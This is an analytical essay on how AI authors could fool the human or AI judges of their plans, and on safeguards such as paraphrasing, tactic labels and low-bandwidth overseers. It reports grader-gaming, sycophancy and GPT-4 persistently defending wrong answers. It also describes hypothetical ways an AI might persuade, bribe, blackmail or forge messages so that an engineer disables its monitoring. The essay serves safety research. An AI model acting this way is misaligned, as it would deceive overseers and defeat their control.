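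The model also predicts that people are hardest to fool about a situation that makes up nearly all of its category, because a persuader has little to transfer from elsewhere. An engineer who assesses dams every week should therefore be less impressed by aerospace parts than a minister who approves one dam in a career.

This kind of manipulation probably needs little precision. A summary could reword everything around "aerospace-grade" and still get the undeserved points, as long as the evaluator makes the same association.

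### Authors that aim for the grade

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against building AI agents whose goal is to get high grades for their plans. Suppose an AI meant to make diamonds has one part that proposes plans and another, the grader, that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the first part's only goal is high grades, it has an incentive to look for plans that fool the grader, and it will favor plans that make diamonds only when they happen to earn the best grade.

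Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child values hard work. The other values plans that the mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. But as the second child gets better at predicting the mother's ratings, the child discovers that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan involving him. A clever enough child would find much larger mistakes in her ratings. The first child might also make mistakes, but has no reason to look for them.

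The argument is about what a finished agent is trying to do. It doesn't rule out using grades during training, and it doesn't apply to someone who compares three plans and picks the best. Turner estimated about a 5% chance that anyone would train a grader that could withstand an agent of similar intelligence. Simplifying the task wouldn't help much, because even a grader that judges flower planting can make mistakes.

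In the scoring model, a wider search is still useful if all the plans are honest and both worth and error follow bell curves. The best-scoring of a million plans would have an average worth of about 2.4, compared with 0.77 for the best-scoring of ten, although its score would be far too high. A wide search ends badly only if very large errors are easier to find than very good plans. This is plausible when an author designs plans around the judge's weaknesses, because there may be no limit to how good a dam can be made to sound, even though the dam itself can only be so good.

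Other researchers replied that Turner's alternative has a similar weakness. To make an AI value diamonds, a trainer has to reward it for making them, and if the trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones, the AI may learn to value pictures. It would then pursue the wrong goal just as hard. The critics also argued that a grader can be good enough without being perfect. For example, it could read the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and refuse any plan that would make the AI much cleverer than the grader.

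Turner answered that values can be slightly wrong and still lead to good results, because an agent that values diamonds doesn't search for ways to deceive itself about them. That seems right for small errors, but it doesn't help if training taught the agent to value the wrong thing. The dispute is mainly about which kind of AI is safer to build. The critics accept that an agent trying to maximise its grade will exploit any errors it can find, so a grader facing such an agent must be much more reliable than one grading honest plans.

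A milder version of the problem can appear even if an AI doesn't want high grades. Developers often train language models partly to produce answers that people approve of. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this training could make a model's wrong answers more convincing. People with a few minutes to check accepted more of the wrong answers, while the model got no better at the tasks. The result shows that approval training can have this effect, but it is weak evidence of how often it does now, because models and training methods have changed. According to *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), researchers still commonly blame such training for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence.

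### When a judge questions the author

A sensible evaluator asks about a plan's weak points, but if a persuasive AI wrote the plan, every question gives the AI another chance to persuade. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Kate Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which questioned the model's suggestions.

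GPT-4 tended to defend its original conclusion, even when it was wrong. It first responded with more statistics. If the consultants pressed on, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but still kept to its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed their recommendation, so the account doesn't show how often this pressure worked. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

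*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) directly measured the decisions of 407 people in Britain about a fictional city's planned automatic flood barriers. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting aside money for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, questioned an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

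Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% switched to rejecting it, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, which expressed opinions and made no factual claims.

The assistant's style affected people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions. A plain assistant lowered confidence the most. Adding either a warm tone or references to the participant's job and hobbies weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. The decision to reject the budget seems to have depended mostly on the arguments, or simply on having heard them.

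However, Yazan and colleagues had no control group that decided twice without talking to the assistant. The experts also had no chance to reply, and the participants had nothing at stake. Since the scenario had no right answer, the study can't show whether people's decisions got worse. The results do suggest that a coarse evaluator can also be manipulated into rejecting a plan, so a rival who can't improve a bad plan can still talk the evaluator out of a good one.

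People who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they rated its competence lower. Distrusting an adviser may therefore do little to protect people from its arguments.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each on questions with known answers, such as whether a particular student would pass a class. For every question, participants saw an AI's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation that the AI had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

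People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate. More persuasive wording didn't increase how often people followed the AI, and the extremely persuasive explanations may have put some people off. In an unplanned analysis, explanations increased agreement with the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as with its right ones.

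Participants learned the correct answer after every decision, so they had more feedback than most people who approve plans. The AI also explained its predictions in good faith, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would resist an AI that tried to mislead them. It does show that even a plain explanation can make people more likely to agree with an AI without making their judgments more accurate.

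### AI systems as judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired and can read every page, but it may give credit for the wrong things. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to change each other's answers to factual questions and their positions on matters of opinion. Some persuaders sent only their argument. Others also sent the reasoning they had written while preparing it, which the researchers sometimes replaced with other text.

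| What the persuader sent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Argument only | 46.3% |
| Argument and its reasoning | 65.8% |
| Argument and meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Argument and a repeated conclusion | 70.9% |
| Argument and another model's reasoning | 32.4% |

The real reasoning raised the success rate by 19.5 points, and meaningless padding of the same length raised it by 16, about 82% as much. By this measure, most of the benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

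The content still mattered. Adding another model's reasoning about the same question made the argument less persuasive, perhaps because the two often conflicted. The models were harder to persuade on factual questions than on matters of opinion, and those that reasoned before answering were harder to persuade of wrong answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several were small, so length may sway current models less.

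Zhao and colleagues also had some models pass an argument on in their own words. The success rate fell from 54.2% to 19.6% in one chain on factual questions, but rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.5%, in another on matters of opinion. If a judge only hears a plan second-hand, the case for a false claim may therefore weaken much more than the case for a debatable one.

Wording had a smaller effect than the type of pressure in experiments by Islam and colleagues. They asked five AI models questions about images, such as what time a clock showed. Whenever a model answered correctly, they asked again with a user pressing for a particular wrong answer. The user might state that answer, claim expertise or say that most people agreed.

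A flat statement worked best, changing 58% of correct answers on average, compared with 45% for a claim of authority. The models varied widely. Averaged over five types of pressure, Gemini 3 Flash gave in 17% of the time and Mistral Small 4 gave in 60%.

The researchers then wrote three more paraphrases of each type of pressure and repeated part of the experiment. Success varied 2.1 times as much between types as between paraphrases of the same type, on a scale based on the odds of giving in. Flat statements remained the most effective type whichever paraphrase the user chose. So the wording mattered somewhat, but someone who knew the general approach wouldn't need the exact words.

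These models were answering questions rather than judging plans, and a model that gives in to a user might still be hard for a plan's author to fool. But the experiment shows that an AI can work out the right answer and then abandon it without seeing any new evidence. Most benchmarks would miss this weakness because they measure a model's accuracy when nobody is pressing it to change its answer.

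### But can't engineers check the plan?

Engineering plans may leave less room for rhetoric than political arguments do, because calculations and tests can prove an author wrong. Some evidence supports this. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI often gave up on a false answer that anyone could refute by doubling a number. Zhao and colleagues also found that AI models were harder to persuade about facts than about opinions. Checking limits how much undeserved credit an author can get, and that limit matters more here than the judge's average accuracy.

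A coarse evaluator, by definition, doesn't check most details, and a claim that passes a check can still mislead. The shampoo did contain silk, and the model by Mullainathan and colleagues gives the same result even when buyers can verify what a seller says. An inspector could confirm that every part of the dam's control system is aerospace-grade without asking whether that makes the dam safer.

Some of the most important parts of an engineering plan also depend on judgement. The people who read about the flood barriers had to decide whether to approve the experts' budget for the project's risks, and no test before construction could have settled that. Forecasts of cost and demand leave similar room for persuasion.

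Computer programs are among the easiest things to test, but in the 2024 research on approval training, the trained model sometimes wrote faulty programs that passed every test written by the people judging them. Bun's much larger set of tests also missed 19 bugs, even though nobody had designed those bugs to get past it.

The author of a plan often decides what goes into its summary. In the earlier example of a plan with 20 essential parts, a summary showing that ten of them were right raised the estimated chance that the plan would work from 36% to 60%. That calculation assumed the author hadn't picked those ten because they were right. Almost every such plan has at least ten sound parts, so an author who knows which they are can nearly always fill the summary with sound parts. A judge who suspects this should leave the estimate at 36%, even if an engineer has carefully checked all ten parts.

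## Would much stronger persuasion depend on exact wording?

In experiments so far, AI persuaders have moved average opinion by up to about 25 points on a 100-point scale, and changes in political opinion mostly fade within months. Some AI safety researchers worry about "superpersuasion", in which a system could do far more, such as talk a careful engineer into switching off the software that monitors it. Nobody has seen this happen, so there is only indirect evidence on whether it would still work if the messages were paraphrased.

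### Two pictures of a stronger persuader

One possibility is that the AI persuades people the way a gifted salesperson or cult leader does, only better. It is charming and reliable, earns the engineer's trust over several weeks, and reports true facts while leaving out the awkward ones. When it then says that the monitoring software keeps raising false alarms, the engineer believes it. This kind of persuasion should mostly still work if reworded. A colleague who retyped every message in different words might remove some of the charm, but the AI's record of good advice would remain.

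The other possibility is that human minds are vulnerable to adversarial examples. A strange sentence or a few seconds of sound might bypass conscious thought and affect someone's judgement the way an optical illusion affects sight. It could work quickly, even on people with no reason to trust its author. Changing a few words might remove the effect.

An input can bypass conscious thought without depending on exact details. Two equal lines look unequal when one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails, and this illusion still works if you redraw it by hand in another colour.

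### How much searching would it take?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to measure how hard it would be to find an attack on a person, meaning a series of messages that makes them stop cooperating honestly. A clever argument for sabotaging a shared project is one example. Having ten copies of the same person doesn't protect against such an attack, because an argument that works on one will work on them all.

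Imagine someone who writes messages at random, sometimes typing nonsense, sometimes asking about events in their own life, and sometimes choosing a topic by flipping coins. Let µ(Q) be the chance that this process produces a particular message Q. The complexity of Q is then:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the chance of finding the message. A message with a complexity of 10 bits turns up about once in a thousand tries.

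Christiano guessed from intuition how many random messages a thoughtful, well-briefed AI researcher could read before meeting an attack. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ messages (about 27 bits) and unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but didn't know at what point between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. He expected that someone would find a better definition of complexity.

People could test the lower figure, 100 million messages. Someone who writes one every 30 seconds during working hours would write about 200,000 a year, so 100 million would take one person 500 years. Christiano suspected that a little deliberate effort would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times more often than random writing, which would cut the time to between six months and 50 years.

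| Search | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 12 drafts | 12 | 3.6 |
| Christiano's "fairly safe" number | 10⁸ | 27 |
| Christiano's "unsafe" number | 10³⁰ | 100 |
| Any ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000 | 10⁴³ | 143 |
| Any barely visible change to a small colour picture | 10¹³⁷,⁰⁰⁰ | 457,000 |

How much selection a message needs depends on how rare working messages are, not on how long it is. Nearly anyone who believes "Your house is on fire" will run outside, whether you say "house" or "home". Suppose an exact message has a complexity of 60 bits. If only that wording works, finding it takes 60 bits of selection. If a million equally likely rewordings would also work, finding one of them takes about 40 bits, because a million is about 2²⁰.

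An attack that depends on exact wording is therefore harder to find than one that doesn't, other things being equal. But an attack can be very hard to find and still survive paraphrase. Mathematicians may need a century to find a proof, but once they have it, they can explain it in their own words. A rare argument might be like that, and k(Q) doesn't distinguish a rare idea from a rare phrase.

Current experiments use little selection of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the best of 12 drafts, which is about 3.6 bits of selection per reply, and this added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. If the persuasiveness of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 10⁸ drafts would be about 3.5 times as far above average as the best of 12, and the best of 10³⁰ about 7 times as far. The gains would then be roughly 8 and 16 points, respectively, which would make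 a formidable persuader but not an irresistible one. A search could produce superpersuasion only if there are rare messages that work far better than the bell curve predicts.

Nobody could try 10³⁰ messages on people one by one, but feedback makes a search much faster. Blindly guessing a number between 1 and 100 million takes about 50 million tries on average, but someone who hears "higher" or "lower" after each guess needs at most 27. Computers find adversarial images in a similar way, by calculating how each small change to a picture would affect a neural network's answer. Researchers can't calculate this for a brain, so they have used neural networks as stand-ins.

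### Pictures that fool machines and, slightly, people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) searched for changes to images that would fool ten image-recognition networks at once, hoping that the same changes would also fool people. They gave each network an extra layer that imitated how the eye blurs things away from the centre of vision.

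The researchers showed 38 people each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by scrambled patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. Sometimes neither label was right, for instance when the researchers had altered a picture of an aeroplane to make networks answer "dog". People then picked the targeted label more than half the time, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

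People with unlimited time generally recognised the altered pictures correctly, so Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested for a subtler influence. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which was more like a cat. In an example from Google DeepMind (2024), both pictures show an omelette, one altered to make networks answer "cat" and the other to make them answer "truck".

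The smallest alteration changed each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255. With it, people chose the targeted picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that the researchers hadn't used to design the patterns made the targeted choice 85.3% of the time. Measured from chance, the effect on people was about 6% as large as the effect on the network. Larger changes had more effect, but even with changes of up to 16 levels, people made relatively few mistakes when they were just asked to name what a picture showed.

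Other researchers doubt that people and networks have much in common here. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined earlier claims that people can guess how a machine will label an adversarial image. The agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. This criticism applies less to the result from Veerabadran and colleagues, who used more natural pictures and stricter controls. But it's a good reason not to read much into a forced choice between two odd answers.

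Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) report the strongest effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered photographs, mostly of animals, using neural networks trained to resist small changes. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alteration was aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

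These alterations were bigger than the ones in the omelette pictures. Spread evenly over the picture, the change comes to about 20 levels per colour value instead of 2. That is enough to draw faint but recognisable animal features, so it's debatable whether the pictures fooled people or whether people correctly reported what the new pictures showed. Still, the particular pattern clearly mattered, because random changes of the same size leave people's recognition intact, and patterns designed with ordinary networks barely affected them.

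### How fragile are the patterns?

In both sets of subtle-image experiments, the researchers also tested a flipped version of the pattern. Flipping keeps the amount of change the same but stops the pattern from lining up with the edges and textures in the picture. In the 2018 experiment, the flipped patterns changed the answers of test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the original patterns succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made fewer mistakes with the flipped patterns. In a similar experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

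So the pattern has to fit the picture, but the flipping test doesn't show how precisely. Flipping does drastic damage, more like shuffling the words of a sentence than paraphrasing it. A closer parallel to paraphrasing would be photographing the finished picture from another angle, or having someone repaint it, and then testing whether it still influences people.

Some findings hint that the patterns that influence people are the more robust ones, which still work when the network or viewing angle changes. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat picture altered so that networks label it a dog. People can plainly see the resemblance to a dog when the alteration has to fool ten networks, but it fades as the number of networks falls. The same paper describes earlier adversarial images designed to work from several angles, such as a cat that networks label as a computer, which contain shapes that look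 computer-like to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also cites research in which making a pattern robust to such changes brought it closer to what people perceive.

If this holds generally, an input that works on many different minds must use something those minds share, and will probably still work if it is changed somewhat. An input that depends on a quirk of one network or one brain can be more fragile, but its designer would need to know that brain very well.

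At the far end of this range, the changes are no longer hidden. In *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026), AI models repeatedly edited pictures of products, houses, job candidates and hotels to make other AI models choose them. The edits changed things like lighting and background but kept the subject the same. They also shifted choices among 154 human participants. A photographer could probably recreate much of the effect from a written description such as "warm light, tidier room", so this is a recognisable form of persuasion, even though an automated search found it.

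### What about words?

These image experiments seem to have no published equivalent for text, and the closest results measure something else. An equivalent would use a machine to find a small, meaningless change of wording, then show that it changes what people believe.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults read texts in which nine computer methods had swapped words to make language-processing programs give the wrong label. The readers correctly labeled 72% of the altered texts and 89% of the originals. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the swaps often changed the meaning, which these methods are supposed to preserve. For example, someone would misjudge a film review if "terrible" had been replaced with "terrific".

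In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and Srikant (2024) used a language model to pick sentences that would raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas, and the sentences had those effects in new people. This shows that a model can predict how part of a reader's brain will respond. The response depended mostly on how surprising and well formed the sentences were, and many different sentences share those properties. The experiment did not measure whether the sentences changed anyone's beliefs.

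Other researchers have steered people's choices through interaction. In a 2020 paper, Amir Dezfouli and colleagues trained an AI to decide when people in a simple game would receive rewards, and it led them to prefer a target option. The AI could respond to each choice, so it relied on feedback rather than on one perfectly chosen input.

Some theorists argue that every mind must have weak spots. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that in any system that sorts square pictures into categories, a small change can move nearly any picture to a different category, except for pictures in at most one category. The number of pixels that must change grows in proportion to the picture's width, not to its total number of pixels, which is a million for a picture 1,000 pixels wide.

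The proof also applies to people, insofar as they sort pictures into fixed categories. But nearly all possible pictures are meaningless static, so a result that holds for nearly all pictures may not hold for photographs of animals. An equivalent theorem about text would have the same problem, since nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish. The proof also doesn't show that a small change can produce whichever answer an attacker wants.

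Text also gives an attacker fewer options than images do. Changing each colour value in a small picture by at most 2 levels allows about 10¹³⁷,⁰⁰⁰ variations, and a viewer would hardly notice any of them. Ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000 allow about 10⁴³ combinations, and readers notice every word. Long conversations, sound and video allow far more variation, so people who find the idea of ten hypnotic words absurd might reasonably be less sure about five seconds of specially designed audio.

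### Is such persuasion possible at all?

The economist Bryan Caplan said on an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed there must be limits to manipulation but said nobody knows exactly where they are.

Caplan is probably right about ten ordinary words from a stranger, and many people who worry about superpersuasion would agree with him. But his example combines a very short message with an act that almost everyone resists, so it doesn't rule out a long conversation that gets an engineer to approve something slightly unsafe. He also argued that if AI were unusually good at writing arguments that anger people or bring them onto the streets, we would have seen it already. That was a fair point in 2023, before AI out-argued elite human debaters,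 though winning a debate is still far short of controlling someone.

The history of hidden advertising gives sceptics some support. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing hidden messages during a film had made people buy more popcorn and Coca-Cola. He later admitted making up the result, and a 1996 review of 23 studies found that hidden advertising had little or no effect on what people chose.

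Another objection is that minds differ, behave unpredictably and can be only partly observed, so an attacker who needs the exact words for one person may have no way to find them. The small gains from personalisation in political experiments fit this view. So does *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), which describes pictures designed to get different answers from particular people. Training a network on a group's answers improved its predictions by about 4%, and tuning it to an individual improved them by about 2%. People do differ in ways a model can learn, but here learning about the individual helped less than learning about the group.

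Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both sets of subtle-image experiments, draws a more worrying conclusion. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he put the bias from the smallest changes at only 2% to 3%, but feared what an AI could do with live video, audio and text based on his online history. "I wouldn't stand a chance," he said. He compared it to losing two hours to Twitter, whose software merely rearranges existing posts. The persuasion he fears doesn't depend on exact wording. A feed can hold someone's attention with thousands of posts, and swapping any one for a similar post would make little difference.

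Believers in superpersuasion also point to cult leaders and exceptional salespeople. Each of them fails with most people, but perhaps nearly everyone would fall for at least one of them. If so, an AI that could imitate them all would succeed much more often, though it would be hard to know which approach to use on each person. Cults also don't rely on words alone. They surround a recruit with people who agree, and in the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, a single dissenter removed most of the pressure to conform. An AI talking to someone who still has sceptical friends would lack that advantage.

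The dispute is partly about what counts as persuasion. People who call superpersuasion impossible often imagine talk alone making anyone agree. Those who take it seriously may also include bribery, blackmail and deception, all of which already make people do things they would otherwise refuse. An offer of £50,000 means the same in any wording, though the AI would need access to the money. A threat can also be reworded and still work, as long as the victim believes the AI can carry it out.

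Deception can require more precision. A forged message from the engineer's manager may have to name the right project, mention last week's meeting and arrive while the manager is away, and one mistake could expose it. That makes it conjunctive, like a machine with no spare parts. But the message has to be exact only in how it matches the facts the engineer can check, so a paraphrase with the same details and timing would be just as convincing, unless the engineer knew the manager's writing style well enough to notice the difference.

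## Does rewriting or limiting what people see protect them?

Rewording everything an AI writes before anyone reads it would be an easy safeguard only if persuasion depended on exact wording. In experiments so far, much of an AI's persuasive effect has come from facts and reasoning, which a good paraphrase keeps. Most plans would also survive a careful rewording, because it keeps their content. We therefore have to judge each safeguard by how much persuasion it removes and how much it damages the plan.

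### Having a weaker model reword everything

Some AI safety researchers propose that a developer testing a powerful new model should have a weaker model rephrase its answers before staff see them. A message that relied on a strange choice of words would probably lose its effect when rephrased. Another weak model could rephrase what staff type, giving the powerful model fewer clues about who they are and how to influence them. Under the proposal, the developer also wouldn't train the powerful model on people's reactions to the rephrased answers, since that might teach it what still persuades them after rephrasing.

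Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, tested whether paraphrasing makes the style of a text less persuasive. They had language models rewrite short texts, such as clickbait and appeals for donations, to sound more or less persuasive. People then judged which version in each of 2,697 pairs used more persuasive language, and by how much. The researchers trained a scoring model on these judgements and used it to compare 200 new texts with paraphrases by five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They asked the five models only to paraphrase, but on average each one made the language less persuasive.

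People who checked a batch of Llama 3's paraphrases also thought the originals sounded slightly more persuasive. Their average score was 1.13, where 1 means the original sounds marginally more persuasive and 3 means much more. But when the researchers told Llama 3 that it was a tabloid journalist, its paraphrases usually sounded more persuasive than the originals. A developer who relied on rewording would therefore have to control the rewriter's instructions.

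Pauli and colleagues measured language, not whether anyone changed their mind. They also chose originals that already showed signs of persuasive writing, so the models had plenty to tone down. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may paraphrase differently.

Later experiments on people suggest that a milder style may give little protection. The AI that Costello and colleagues told only to inform people worked about as well as the one told to persuade them. But it was giving evidence against mostly false theories, and a manipulative message might depend more on its style. The closest tests of AI rewording, by Dash and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues, also gave no clear sign that it weakens persuasion.

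A rewriter may also find little manipulative language to remove. Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in an AI's replies about public policy. They found cues in 30.3% of replies when they explicitly steered the model towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Deleting every cue would therefore have left about 70% of the steered model's replies unchanged.

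Rewording can also weaken a plan's conclusions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays about whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among people who had no AI. AI-edited drafts also differed greatly in meaning from the ones people wrote themselves. A warning against building on a floodplain is much less useful if rewording turns it into a list of considerations on both sides.

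Rewording can also introduce wrong numbers. If a plan contains 500 numbers and the weaker model copies each correctly 99.9% of the time, about four in ten reworded plans will contain at least one wrong number. It would be safer to leave calculations, drawings and code unchanged and reword only the prose around them.

Developers could test rewording without waiting for a superhuman persuader. They could train a strong model to steer conversations with a weaker model standing in for a person, then measure how much less the strong model succeeds when its messages are reworded. But the strong model might succeed by finding odd inputs that confuse only that weaker model. We would then learn little about whether rewording protects people from persuasion in a long, ordinary conversation.

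### Telling people what the AI is doing

Another option is to leave the AI's messages intact and add information about them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation. If a reply uses flattery, for example, the interface tags it, highlights the relevant words and explains what hidden aim they may serve.

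In one experiment, 488 people sought advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. People who saw labels revealing the AI's tactics and possible motives moved 78% less towards its objective than people who didn't. Because the labels revealed both, we can't tell which mattered more. Everyone was talking to a manipulative AI, so we also don't know how often such labels would put people off good advice.

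The amount of information matters as well. Twelve people who tried an early version of the interface rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic so far, and found it overwhelming. They paid more attention to short tags directly under the messages, so Smith and colleagues kept the tags and dropped the panel.

Simpler measures may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to an AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training. This made their odds of being persuaded by an AI 42% lower, which would reduce a 50% chance of being persuaded to about 37%. The result only just reached statistical significance.

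Not every warning works, however. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Costello and colleagues found that warning people that an AI would try to change their minds didn't clearly reduce its effect. That may be good when the AI is right, because a warning that weakened every argument would also make people less likely to correct their mistakes.

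### Giving each judge almost nothing to read

Limiting an AI to roughly the length and speed of a human debater reduced its effect on political opinions by 30%. Some proposals for testing powerful models are stricter. They would allow less than one message every four minutes and require an hour's break after each hour of conversation. Staff would start with text and add images, audio and video later.

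Paul Christiano's idea of a low-bandwidth overseer, a judge who sees only very short messages, is much more extreme. To assess something large, the system keeps dividing the question until each part fits in a few words. Copies of the judge answer these small questions, and they can pass material to each other without reading it. "Is this dam safe?" might lead to "Can the foundation carry the load?" and eventually to "Is 41 greater than 38?" The judge who answers the last question never reads a moving account of the town that needs the water.

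Christiano calls 10⁸ possible messages "fairly safe" and 10³⁰ "unsafe." If typical English carries about 2.6 bits of information per word, these numbers allow messages of roughly 10 and 38 words. At five bits per word, they allow only about 5 and 20 words. In random lowercase letters, they allow about 5 and 20 letters, because random letters are less predictable than ordinary English and so each carries more information.

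If there are few enough possible messages, a developer could in principle record the judge's answer to each one and look for messages that cause trouble. The list of answers could then replace the judge. But this also means the system can't use any skill that depends on seeing the whole.

When translating, for example, people use the rest of a sentence, and knowledge they can't easily put into words, to decide what each part means. Christiano accepts that judges who saw only small pieces would translate less well, but suggests that they could consult outside help, such as human translators, if they found a safe way to use the answers. Critics reply that much of human judgement may be just as hard to divide into small, explicit steps.

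Some tasks are easier to divide than they seem. In one game, two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One might say it's a cat because it has pointy ears, and then defend that by describing where two lines meet. If they still disagree, they eventually argue about a single pixel, and the judge may look only at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily.

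Engineering plans are harder to divide into separate questions when a fault lies in how the parts work together. A judge asked only whether the joint on the space shuttle Challenger had a backup seal would correctly have said yes. To find the fault, someone would have had to ask whether cold could stiffen both seals at once. If the AI that wrote a plan also chooses the questions, it can leave out the ones that would reveal such faults.

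Dividing the work can also make the verdict depend on every answer being right. If a verdict needs 1,000 correct answers and judges get each one right 99.9% of the time, all 1,000 answers will be right only 37% of the time. Judges would have to recheck one another's answers, or the system would have to tolerate some mistakes.

### What a persuader can do with fewer messages

Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, calculate how much less an idealised persuader can achieve when messages are limited. In their example, a firm has many projects, half good and half bad, and wants investors to approve as many as possible. Investors earn 1 from each good project they approve and lose 7 from each bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good.

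If the firm says nothing, investors approve nothing. If it tells the truth about every project, they approve the good ones, which are half the total. But the firm can do better with a test that passes every good project and one in seven bad ones. Investors know how the test works, and they approve every project that passes because 7/8 of those are good. Approvals rise to 4/7 of all projects, or about 57%.

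Now suppose the firm can send only one pass-or-fail message for every two projects. If it describes half of its projects and ignores the rest, approvals fall to 29% of all projects. It can do better by sending one message about each pair. Pairs with two good projects always pass, pairs with one good project pass a sixth of the time, and pairs with none always fail. Investors then approve a third of all projects. With codes that cover many projects at once, the firm can get close to 52%, which Le Treust and Tomala prove is the maximum.

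The same formula gives the maximum for other limits:

| Pass-or-fail messages per project | Highest share of projects approved | Share of the firm's unlimited effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 91% |
| 0.69 or more | 57% | 100% |

Halving the number of messages may reduce the firm's effect by only 9%, and even one message for every ten projects could preserve about a third of the original effect.

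Noise has a similar effect, because the limit depends on how much information gets through reliably. A persuader who can repeat a message often enough can overcome random noise, so noise protects people much better when the number of messages is also limited.

Although the firm gets fewer approvals, investors don't benefit. In every row of the table, they earn nothing on average, because their gains from good projects exactly cancel their losses from bad ones. An honest firm with enough messages would earn them an average of 0.5 per project. If the limit applied to an honest firm, investors would earn less than that, because the firm couldn't tell them about every project.

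The theory covers persuaders who choose which facts to reveal, but not those who exploit biases. It assumes that investors reason perfectly and know the firm's rule for sending messages. Real investors probably couldn't decode one message about hundreds of projects, so a limit might hurt a persuader more in practice. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) studies a single decision without noise, where the persuader must choose from a fixed list of categories, as on a rating form. Each category can still carry a precise message, so a short form limits a persuader's options without making the answers vague.

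### Checking instead of judging

A test can show whether a pump prototype moves enough water, no matter how well its designer writes. Tests like this can replace some of a judge's opinions. Software developers can sometimes go further and ask for a formal proof, in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a mathematical argument about what the code can do.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 ways of running code from these libraries and show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish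 without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks.

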